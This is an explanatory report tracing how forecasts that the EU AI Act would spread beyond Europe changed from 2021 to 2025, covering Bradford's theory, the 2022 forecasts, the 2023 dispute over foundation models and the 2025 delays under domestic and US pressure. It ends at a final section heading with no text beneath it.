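# How expectations of an AI Act Brussels effect changed from 2021 to 2025

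## What is a Brussels effect, and why was one expected of the AI Act in 2021 and 2022?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Many officials in Brussels expected it to change how companies build AI outside Europe, much as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, had changed how they handle personal data. The Brussels effect is this spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without treaties or coercion.

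The term comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she sought to explain why the EU alone could set rules for the world in fields as different as antitrust, privacy and the environment.

The effect takes two forms. In the de facto effect, companies apply EU rules to products they sell outside the EU, though no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on the EU's. The GDPR is the usual example of both. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (June 2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed to the consent requests that websites now show all over the world. Websites find it simpler to use one procedure for everybody than a separate one for Europeans. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) cited a 2019 count in which 58% of popular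 websites gave US users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. For the de jure effect, they counted six countries with rules similar to the GDPR's, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

The GDPR is an imperfect precedent because it spread only partly through market forces. It also binds any organisation that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever that organisation is based, and it rewards countries whose laws the Commission finds adequate with easier data transfers. The AI Act as proposed had a narrower reach and offered no comparable reward to countries that copied it.

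### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world only if five conditions hold. It must have a consumer market so large that foreign firms would lose too much by leaving. It must have regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules. It must be willing to make those rules strict, since a firm that meets the strictest standard can usually sell under laxer ones too. The rules must apply to something inelastic, such as consumers, who stay where they live, rather than capital, which can move to a friendlier country. Finally, making separate versions for separate markets must cost a firm more than making a single version.

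In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview published in spring 2021, Bradford (2021) said that the last condition matters most in the theory because it explains why firms standardise in some fields and not in others. The obstacle to separate versions may be legal (two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another), technical (a firm may be unable to split its data systems by region) or economic (long production runs are cheaper).

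Foreign firms adjust to EU rules, though they would often prefer different ones, because losing the EU market would cost more, as Bradford (2014) explained in *Exporting Standards*. Once exporters have paid for compliance, they have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that domestic rivals have to pay as well. In Bradford's account, this lobbying is how the de facto effect leads to the de jure effect. The evidence for this is thin, though. Siegmann and Anderljung found that such lobbying was common for Californian and US rules but had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing.

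In the 2014 article, Bradford argued that other governments could do little to restrain the EU, and that the limits on the Brussels effect would come from inside the EU. By 2021, Bradford's list of things that might end the effect included the EU's shrinking share of the world economy, Brexit, populist parties, and techniques such as geo-blocking that make it easier to serve different versions of a product to different countries. Bradford doubted that any of these would weaken the effect soon. The list did not include US pressure on the EU to loosen its rules, which was prominent by 2025.

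### From a "GDPR for AI" to the April 2021 proposal

European politicians cited the GDPR as a model for AI rules before there was a bill. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, told the G20 summit in Japan in June 2019 that the next Commission should deliver "regulation similar to the General Data Protection Regulation" to make clear that AI serves humanity, according to *At G-20, Merkel Calls for Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2019), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. Five months later, the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "With the General Data Protection Regulation we set the pattern for the world" and demanded the same for AI (*Speech by President-elect von der Leyen in the European Parliament Plenary*, 2019). A European Commission speech of 2020 used nearly the same words.

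Both leaders were stating ambitions. Merkel asked for a law like the GDPR but did not predict that it would spread, and von der Leyen wanted the EU to set a pattern but did not explain why others would follow it. "GDPR for AI" is Siegmann and Anderljung's shorthand for the two calls. The press was more willing to make predictions. In *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, Meyer (2019) told *Fortune* readers to watch Berlin because German ideas about data tend to end up on the international stage. Expectations were lower closer to the EU institutions. Von der Leyen had promised an AI bill within 100 days, but Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported rumours that it would be rather hollow. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper instead, and the bill took another fourteen months.

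The April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers by risk. It banned the top tier, which covered subliminal manipulation that causes harm, "social scoring" by public authorities, and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. The second tier, high-risk systems, covered parts of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and technical documentation, provide for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and pass a conformity assessment before sale. For chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, the only duty was to tell people about them, and all other systems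 had no new duties. Fines ran up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for banned uses and breaches of the data rules, and up to €20 million or 4% for other breaches. The proposal set no specific duties for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and which researchers were then starting to call foundation models.

By 2022, lawmakers were also citing the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to Engler's Brookings analysis. It described a common belief among EU policymakers that the first major jurisdiction with a general AI law would gain a lasting economic advantage. Engler wrote partly to test that belief, as did Siegmann and Anderljung, who had found no sustained study of it.

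### One version or two

A multinational company that faces a new EU rule can leave the EU or stay. If it stays, it can sell its EU-compliant version everywhere, a choice called non-differentiation, or it can keep a second version for the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung treated this second decision as a comparison of profits outside the EU. In symbols, the company sells one version if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

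R₁ is what the EU-compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the compliance cost that grows with each extra sale or customer there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making that separate version fit other countries' laws, and D is the cost of running two products side by side. The fixed cost of meeting the EU rule is left out because a company that stays in the EU has already paid it.

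Much depends on D, which is determined by how early in development the two versions must diverge. If a rule affects the training data, the company may need to train and maintain two models. If the company only has to add an on-screen label or filter the output, a second version costs almost nothing. Tesla once met stricter European rules on driver assistance with a software update that limited Autopilot in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere.

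Engler's best example, LinkedIn, shows how the same legal category can lead to opposite predictions. LinkedIn uses algorithms to place job advertisements and recommend candidates, and many of them would count as high-risk. They learn from one worldwide network of users, so a European version would be hard to separate, and LinkedIn would probably change its models and their documentation for everyone. Its owner, Microsoft, would then have good reason to oppose any foreign law that conflicted with the EU's, which would push other countries' rules towards the EU's.

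In a November 2022 online debate with Anderljung, hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and published as *Policy Debate* (2022), Engler described firms that build résumé-screening software for individual employers. They often train a new model for each job posting, fitted to one company's data, one language and one country's hiring law. Because the versions already differ before the EU rule applies, D is close to zero. V₁ is higher because somebody has to clean the data, test the model and oversee its use every time. Such a firm would follow the Act for its European clients and adopt only some of its requirements elsewhere. It might keep logs everywhere, since the code for that is easy to reuse, but skip human oversight outside Europe. Anderljung reasoned the same way that Uber would apply the EU rule worldwide if it used one global system to assign rides, but probably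 not if it ran many local systems.

### What the forecasters expected of each part

The AI industry met Bradford's conditions fairly well. Multinationals dominated it, and Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world market at 15% or more, with one Commission estimate at 22%. But the uses that the Commission classed as high-risk fit the conditions less well. Many are government functions, such as policing and border control, or businesses that already differ by country, such as consumer credit scoring. The Commission also estimated that the high-risk tier would cover only 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Given the EU's share of the world market, the tier's rules would apply directly to roughly 1–3% of the AI sold worldwide. For the Act to reshape the industry, its duties would have to become a norm for systems outside the tier, or extend to the general-purpose AI models on which high-risk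 systems are built.

The forecasts, side by side, look like this for the de facto effect:

| Part of the proposal | Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022 | Brookings (Engler), June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | Likely, where the duties are new | Clear effect, though foreign firms, standards bodies and governments help to shape the rules |
| Hiring, firing and task allocation | Plausible, if buyers see compliance as a mark of quality and the market is not too regional | Strong on international platforms, weak for local software |
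| Biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps, if the EU's duties become the gold standard | No separate forecast |
| Government uses and infrastructure | Likely not | Inspiration for others at most |
| General-purpose AI models | Likely for some | Outside the three categories analysed |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, depending on whether users value it | Worldwide on most websites, less sure in phone apps |
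| Banned uses | Likely not, except perhaps for manipulation | Mostly confined to the EU |

Both forecasts are expressed in words rather than numbers, and the wording is slightly inconsistent. In their summary, Siegmann and Anderljung include "some worker management systems" among the cases where a de facto effect is particularly likely. For the same systems, they use "plausibly" in their table and "unsure" in the detailed discussion, so anyone scoring the prediction has to choose which of the three to use.

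The two Oxford researchers also examined which costs of each high-risk duty were one-off and which recurred. A risk management process is mostly a one-off cost. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company that has such a process for Europe may as well use it everywhere. The researchers thought the same was broadly true of documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not of human oversight, because more customers may require more overseers. The data rules could encourage companies to sell either one global version or a separate European one. Better training data changes the underlying model, which favours a single version, but the draft also asked for data suited to the "specific geographical" setting of use. If regulators read that as a demand for European data,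 companies would have to build a European model, which would weaken the Brussels effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung saw several ways the high-risk duties might come to apply to general-purpose AI models, even though the Commission had not imposed them. Lawmakers might add them. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member-state governments negotiate EU law, had proposed leaving such models out unless their makers intended a high-risk use, but in May 2022 the French presidency proposed applying some of the duties to them. Customers might write the duties into contracts, since a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model needs facts about how the model was trained. Developers might also comply to improve their reputation, or because they entered a high-risk market themselves. Training a large model was already expensive (one estimate for OpenAI's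 GPT-3 was $4.6 million), which gave developers a reason not to train a separate one for Europe. But this argument holds only if compliance requires different training. If developers could satisfy the rules with later adjustments or an output filter, a European version would be cheap. They could also refuse high-risk uses, and OpenAI's guidelines already barred the use of GPT-3 to decide on credit, jobs or housing.

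Engler, supposedly the sceptic, was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that chatbot disclosure would spread beyond Europe. All three agreed that a notice saying "this is an AI system" is trivial to add. Engler expected it to appear everywhere because no company would bother to build a separate chatbot for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a company could just as easily show the notice only to visitors with European internet addresses, and would do so unless customers elsewhere liked it. Since D and V₁ are both near zero, the outcome depends on R₁ and R₂, that is, on whether disclosure attracts customers or puts them off. Neither side had data on that. A 2018 California law required some bots to identify themselves, but nobody had published an evaluation of whether companies extended the practice to other states.

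### Copying by governments, and the rival capitals

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a de jure effect was likely for parts of the Act. They expected it to come mainly through imitation, because other governments would need to decide what a responsible developer of risky AI must do, and the EU would already have worked out an answer. They thought the list of duties for high-risk systems might be copied more widely than the list of which systems count as high-risk, and that this could be the Act's most important effect. In an early sign of imitation, the lawmaker in charge of an AI bill in Brazil's lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration, although the bill took a more sector-by-sector approach. Siegmann and Anderljung cautioned that two governments with the same problem may write similar laws independently, so resemblance is weak evidence of EU influence without a traceable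 link.

They thought the EU was more likely than the United States or China to export its AI rules. A "Washington effect", which in 2022 meant the export of US rules, seemed unlikely because a country can export only rules stricter than those abroad. The United States had generally regulated risks to consumers less strictly than Europe since the 1990s, and White House guidance to federal agencies warned against "a precautionary approach" to AI. Chinese regulators had moved early and strictly on recommendation algorithms, but many companies already made separate products for the Chinese market, so they had no reason to change what they sold elsewhere. Chinese exports might still carry Chinese standards abroad, and governments with similar aims might copy Beijing's laws. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules, because it had borrowed from European law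 before. Within the United States, they thought states such as California were more likely to do so than Congress.

The ranking was relative, so Brussels could come first without having much influence if the other contenders had even less.

### Where Engler and Anderljung really differed

In the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate, Anderljung suggested that maybe "we agree on all the things" and that he and Engler differed only in how to sum up. That was true for much of the hour, including on medical devices. Anderljung expected the new duties to spread worldwide because makers prefer one production line. Engler accepted the point about cost but objected that American companies, the largest makers of medical technology, sell heavily to the EU and would help shape the standards. The bodies that write technical standards for the EU work closely with international ones, which gives foreign firms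 and governments a way to influence the rules. So the devices would change everywhere, but the EU would not have set the terms alone.

Engler conceded that whether that still counts as a Brussels effect depends on the definition. Engler followed Bradford's, in which the EU sets a rule unilaterally and the rule spreads through the EU's market. Siegmann and Anderljung used the term for any spread of EU rules, including through negotiation or trade conditions, and allowed for degrees. Engler's "limited" effect and their "likely" one can therefore describe the same outcome.

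Engler and Anderljung also agreed that the EU should not rush the law. Engler called it short-sighted to hurry for the sake of being first while basic terms, including the definition of AI, were still unsettled. Anderljung, who expected a Brussels effect, reasoned that the EU could take its time because no other large jurisdiction was close to a comparable law, and that if the EU's rules spread, any mistakes in them would spread too.

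Engler and Anderljung disagreed about general-purpose AI models. Engler called the Council's latest draft on them "deeply confused", arguing that it had no workable definition and abandoned the principle of regulating by risk. Engler also argued that standards for a model with thousands of possible uses would do little for safety in any particular one. Engler wanted the legal responsibility to rest mostly with the company that puts a model to a high-risk use, which would have a right to the information it needs from the developer. Anderljung thought the draft was moving in the right direction. Anderljung argued that such models might come to resemble utilities, with a single security flaw harming everyone who builds on them, and that this could justify rules for the supplier. But Anderljung conceded that "general purpose" was probably the wrong target and that a model's place in the supply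 chain mattered more. They were debating whether and how the EU should regulate these models, not forecasting whether its rules would spread.

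## How did the 2023 dispute over foundation models and the 2024 adoption change expectations?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month that Engler and Anderljung debated whether and how the EU should regulate general-purpose AI models. Six days later, the Council adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that already included some rules for such models. Over the following year, those rules became the most disputed part of the bill.

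The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, but a language model has no single purpose. As *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) points out, a public authority that built a service for answering citizens on top of ChatGPT would count as the provider. It would then have to meet the technical requirements, even though it might be unable to change the underlying model.

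The European Parliament wanted to put duties on the developers of foundation models. Its two lead committees backed the idea in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and the full chamber followed in June. The amendments would require every developer of a foundation model, including open-source models, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers would also have to check their training data for bias, test the model with independent experts, register it in an EU database and keep the technical documentation for ten years. Developers of generative models would have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

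Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the bill through Parliament, said the EU "can lead the way" because the law was the first of its kind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave Europe because of the bill, but he dropped the threat within a week. Almada and Radu cite the episode as an example of how hard it is for a large developer to give up the EU market. It is weak evidence, since OpenAI gave up nothing by making the threat or withdrawing it.

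### The November paper

In the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise that applied stricter rules only to "high-impact" models. France, Germany and Italy refused on 10 November and the talks stalled, as Bareis (2023) recounted just before the final round. A week later, President Emmanuel Macron said at a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023)).

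The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper obtained by Reuters. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Reuters in Inquirer Technology, 2023). Each developer would publish a model card describing what its model can do and where it fails, and a new governance body might check the cards. Breaking the code would carry no penalty at first, though the EU could add sanctions later, so it is unclear what made the self-regulation mandatory.

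France, Germany and Italy tied their proposed codes to principles the G7 countries had agreed in the Hiroshima process, as reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. If they had won, the EU would have applied an international standard to foundation models and had few rules of its own to export.

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to play "in the top AI league worldwide". Fortune (2023) suspected that Germany and France wanted to protect their own promising developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral respectively. Apple, Google, Ericsson and SAP were among the companies that signed a letter backing the paper, while one member of the European Parliament called it "a declaration of war", GZERO Media reported.

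### The December deal and its two tiers

Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had settled the foundation-model question in the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. The deal kept the codes as a way for developers of the most powerful models to meet their legal duties, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 developed from them. Parliament also compromised, because most of the duties it had wanted for every foundation model now applied only to the most powerful ones.

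In the lower tier, a developer must keep technical documentation up to date, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Complying with copyright law includes respecting rights holders' decisions to opt out of text and data mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* cites a 2019 directive for this opt-out. Open-source models are largely exempt.

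The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", including open-source ones. Their developers must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses (adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and maintain cybersecurity. The deal set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of duties other than the bans.

A model falls into the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. According to Verdict, experts thought in December 2023 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision.

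The rule uses computing power as a crude proxy for danger, but it leaves developers little room to reclassify their own models. Almada and Radu contrast it with the final rules on high-risk systems, which let a provider declare that its own hiring or credit tool is not high-risk if it follows certain criteria and documents its reasons. No outside body has to confirm the declaration. The compromise therefore loosened the part of the Act that the 2022 forecasters had studied most closely and added firmer rules for models that the Commission had left out of its 2021 proposal.

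### One dispute, two forecasts

The new rules made the case for a Brussels effect stronger than it had been under the 2021 draft. The strictest duties fell on a few large developers, which had the same reason as in 2022 not to build a separate model for Europe. Almada and Radu argued in February 2024 that smaller firms build on those developers' models and cannot produce European editions of them. They added that the systemic-risk rules were stricter than other jurisdictions' practice at the time. Strict regulation is another of Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect.

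Their argument works better for some duties than for others. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in America, so American users benefit even if nobody intends it. But a company can give documentation only to European regulators and customers, at almost no extra cost. It can also easily switch on output filters for a single region, as Siegmann and Anderljung had pointed out in 2022.

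The dispute also supported a gloomier forecast, because the EU's three largest economies had tried to remove the rules that looked most likely to spread. On 11 December, three days after the deal, Macron said in Toulouse that the framework was "not a good idea" and that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" (Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023)). He warned that the EU would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, according to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder innovation*. Some large member states kept resisting parts of the deal until days before EU ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, according to a report that cur.at reproduced.

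Macron's warning about competitiveness cast doubt on the EU's will to keep its rules strict, which Bradford's theory requires, though he made no prediction about whether other countries would copy the Act. Foreign companies deciding whether to reorganise their work around the Act now had reason to ask how long the strict version would last, and foreign governments had heard the president of France describe the law as a handicap.

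Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, answered the criticism in January 2024. She accepted that European firms were at a disadvantage, for example in access to venture capital, but said that regulation "creates market confidence", ANSA (2024) reported. On that view, strict rules help companies sell AI by making customers trust it. Companies might then choose to follow the same rules in other markets, but Vestager offered no evidence that buyers would pay for the reassurance.

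### What officials said at adoption

Officials continued to speak of global leadership throughout. After the December deal, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, referred to Europe's "role as a global standard setter" (Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*). When the Council gave final approval on 21 May 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation", and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* still includes that line.

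The Council's "can" was weaker than "will" and weaker than von der Leyen's 2019 claim that the EU had set the pattern for the world with the GDPR. The Council did not say which countries or companies would follow, by when, or why, so no later event could prove it wrong. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian minister who spoke for the Council presidency, praised the Act for trust and transparency and in the same sentence promised that it would let AI flourish and "boost European innovation" (ERTICO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*). After the November dispute, officials had to defend the law within the EU as well as promote it abroad.

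*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a Parliament research briefing from September 2024, describes the Act as "the first binding worldwide horizontal regulation on AI", where "horizontal" means that it covers AI across all sectors. "Worldwide" here means that the Act was the first such law anywhere in the world, which is not evidence that others would adopt it.

### Bradford in 2023

Bradford remained the best-known optimist about the Brussels effect, but she had reservations. Her June essay "The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" (Foreign Affairs, 2023) described American, Chinese and European approaches that were already diverging and would compete for influence abroad. In September, she repeated in Project Syndicate's *Whose AI Revolution?* that there was no universal model for governing AI and that governments were bound to disagree about how to do it.

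Bradford is more confident in her book *Digital Empires*, published the same autumn. She writes that AI may be "the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" (quoted in Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*), and expects democracies to move from the American market-based model to the European rights-based one. Crum points out that the book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model. Bradford had spent about two years writing it, so her forecast concerns the Act as it stood before the foundation-model dispute, not the rules that came out of it.

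Bradford's reasons had also shifted somewhat from those in her original theory. Discussing *Digital Empires* in an October 2023 interview (Hendrix, 2023), she argued that people and governments around the world had grown resentful of technology companies' power and concluded that the European model restrained it best. That is a reason for governments to copy EU law, but it has little bearing on whether a company would find it too expensive to make two versions of a product.

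Bradford was less sure about enforcement. Asked whether the EU's digital laws might prove ineffective in practice, she called this a real and "very dangerous possibility". She said enforcement of the GDPR had been deficient and the largest companies treated fines as a cost of doing business. She had more hope for newer laws that force platforms to change how they operate, but thought the EU had yet to show that it could make them work.

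### A law that spreads without its values

Almada and Radu, both at the European University Institute in Florence, asked what exactly would spread. The journal received their article on 9 June 2023, before Parliament's vote, and accepted it on 7 August, so their argument predates the November dispute. But they updated the text before it was published on 19 February 2024 to assess the final compromise, including the two tiers.

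They start from the limits of the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself a sufficient basis. The Commission therefore built the Act mainly on the power to harmonise the single market and borrowed its method from product safety law. That method treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity:

risk = probability × severity

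This suits a machine that may injure its operator better than it suits rights, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from many small acts that each look trivial. The Act also states its requirements in abstract terms, so companies and private standards bodies have to decide what they mean. Almada and Radu doubt that engineers meeting in private are the right people to define a fundamental right.

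Almada and Radu agreed with the 2022 studies that the effect would be limited, and thought it most likely for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They feared that it would do harm where it did occur, and called this the "Brussels side-effect". Customers abroad might take compliance with the EU's famously strict rules as proof that a product respected their rights, and developers would neglect whatever the technical standards left out. Governments that lacked expertise might copy the Act, including its gaps.

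They acknowledge that the weaker half of the argument is that other governments will copy the Act. Most countries do not share the EU's constitutional limits and can add rights of their own. Brazil's Senate was already considering a bill that would add such rights.

Their best evidence comes from the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, which was drafting its own AI treaty. A December 2023 draft set out principles for all AI within its scope, whatever the level of risk. The EU's draft negotiating position was to push the treaty towards the AI Act's risk categories and technical standards. If the EU succeeded, it would spread its method by weakening an alternative that might have protected rights better. They thought that the expectation of a Brussels effect gave the EU more leverage in these negotiations, although such negotiation is not itself a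 Brussels effect in Bradford's sense.

### Doubts about copying, and about Europe

Ugo Pagallo, of the University of Turin, doubted that the Act would have much global impact. It combines product-safety audits, rights assessments and voluntary codes, and he called the result a "patchwork effect", according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. This mix would make the Act hard for foreign lawmakers to copy. Pagallo also expected the technology to change faster than the rules. Crum dates this assessment to before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although the work was still awaiting publication a year later.

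The complaint about complexity applies mainly to the de jure effect. A parliament in another country can decline to copy a complex statute, or copy only the few parts it likes, whereas a company that wants European customers has to comply however complex the statute is.

Gikay was harsher in a 2024 article, which Crum also places before the Act's entry into force. Gikay argued that the Act over-regulates, will stifle innovation and drive it out of Europe, and may leave the EU behind in AI. Macron had said something similar in Toulouse. Bradford had already answered this kind of criticism, telling Hendrix that scrapping the Act would not produce a booming European AI industry because Europe's weakness has other causes: a fragmented market, scarce venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent.

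Even if Gikay was right about innovation, a de facto effect could survive, since it depends on how many Europeans buy AI rather than on how many build it. The Act would instead lose influence over other countries' laws, because governments that want their own AI industry are unlikely to copy a law they blame for Europe's lack of one.

Pagallo, Gikay, Almada and Radu had not been among the main forecasters of 2022, so their doubts do not show that the earlier optimists had changed their minds. Meanwhile, other analysts were narrowing the prediction. In March 2024 Csernatoni wrote in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that specific provisions might substantially influence global markets, but that Europe alone would not establish a comprehensive international standard. A week before the Act entered into force, the consultancy Oxford Analytica published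 *EU Artificial Intelligence Act will have limited reach*, which listed obstacles to "copy and paste" among the reasons for its forecast.

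## Why did confidence fall in 2025?

Less than six weeks after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report that listed regulation among the reasons for Europe's economic weakness. Over the next fifteen months, the Commission moved to loosen the Act, the Trump administration pressed it to go further, and few governments elsewhere passed similar laws. Europe's retreat began before Donald Trump returned to office, and the scarcity of similar laws abroad had other causes, although commentators often told a single story of European retreat under American pressure.

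### The EU's own turn

Draghi reported in September 2024 that only 11% of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030, and that 73% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States (Csernatoni 2025, *The EU's AI Power Play*). Csernatoni thought his report traced Europe's weak competitiveness "largely" to inconsistent and restrictive rules, while Bradford took it to blame them only in part. Either way, people who wanted a looser AI Act could now cite Draghi, an eminent European, in support.

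On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, a separate bill from the AI Act. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue, by letting courts presume a causal link that victims could rarely prove. Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris the same day, too late for his speech to have caused the withdrawal. Alemanno (2025) argued that month that Trump's return was too shallow an explanation for the EU's deregulatory push, since von der Leyen had been backing away from her own environmental programme for two years. Macron's complaints about the AI Act also began before Trump's return, in 2023.

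By the summer several governments wanted a pause. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson was the first EU leader to ask for one and that he called the rules "confusing" without common standards. This complaint was more practical than Draghi's. Standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies would use to show compliance, and several member states had not appointed the authorities that would check it. Margrethe Vestager, by then out of office, opposed reopening the text "way too soon". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought constant talk of rewriting the rules damaged Brussels' reputation as a serious rule-setter.

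According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in June 2025 that the EU might weaken the Act's safeguards before they took effect, and later indicated that the Commission would decide by late August whether to introduce a pause. The Commission announced its decision on 19 November, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The AI part of the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

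The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people.

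On 29 July, Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) predicted that internal and US pressure would "likely force" the EU to delay or amend the Act. The EU did both within a year. But the forecast was fairly safe, because Virkkunen had already raised the possibility and "delay or amend" covered almost any kind of retreat.

Bologa's forecast for CEPA was more exact. In her most likely scenario, the bans would stay, while the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose AI models would both be delayed by 12 to 24 months. The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, within her range. But the duties for general-purpose models began on time on 2 August 2025, as Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, had insisted they would. The EU therefore kept to its timetable for the rules that analysts in 2024 had thought among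 the most likely to spread, and postponed those that forecasters in 2022 had mainly focused on.

### Pressure from Washington

In Paris, Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. American technology companies had been hoping for this kind of support. Brookings' *Will Donald Trump make European tech great again?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that "the U.S. government should be defending its companies". In May 2025 Trump threatened a 50% tariff on European goods while talks on digital taxes and technology rules were stuck, according to The Bhutanese's *The “Washington Effect” Could Decide the AI Race*. In Congress, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the EU of censorship, and Bradford later recalled hearings at which the Brussels effect was criticised by name.

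Much of this pressure was aimed at laws other than the AI Act. The committee's complaint concerned content moderation, which the Digital Services Act covers. The best evidence that the pressure worked concerns the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission held back fines against Apple and Meta under that law for several weeks from late March 2025. On 23 April it imposed them, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, as The Nation (2025) reported.

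The trade talks produced no open concession on AI. According to CEPA's *How America First AI Holds an Open Hand to Europe*, Virkkunen reportedly said that digital rules were not negotiable, and the July deal did not mention digital regulation. A joint statement on 21 August committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not name the AI Act. The Commission may still have loosened the Act partly to avoid another quarrel, but that motive is hard to isolate because European leaders were asking for similar changes. At the summit where Vance spoke, Macron said he wanted EU technology law to "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

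The US government also tried to influence third countries. After Trump's tour of Asia in the autumn of 2025, the Consumer Choice Center's *The US Must Restrain Brussels to Win the AI Race* welcomed new agreements that it described as a check on the export of EU digital rules. The Center campaigns against such rules, so its reading of the agreements is hopeful. If it is right, these agreements threaten the de jure effect more directly than tariffs on Europe do, because they give other governments a reason not to copy EU rules even if the EU holds firmly to its own law.

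Forecasters in 2022 had thought about the United States mainly as a rival source of rules. Siegmann and Anderljung ranked the EU's rules as more likely to spread because market forces spread only the stricter rules, but a government can use tariffs to demand laxer ones. Engler came closer to anticipating this kind of pressure. According to Crum's summary of the Brookings analysis, Engler expected that some companies might successfully push back against strict implementation. He also noted that foreign governments could influence technical standards. Both are much weaker forms of pressure than a threat to tax all European exports.

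Bradford had considered American pressure much earlier. Her publication list includes a June 2013 *Huffington Post* article whose title presented transatlantic trade talks as a chance to "rein in the EU's regulatory reach". A year later, she argued that other governments could do little to restrain the EU. In a May 2026 debate, published as Carnegie Europe's *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, she said that how far politics would erode the EU's freedom to regulate was "something I could not predict" when writing her books. She was most worried about the link to defence, because Europeans now had to consider that they might lose American military protection if they enforced a technology law.

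### Counting the copies

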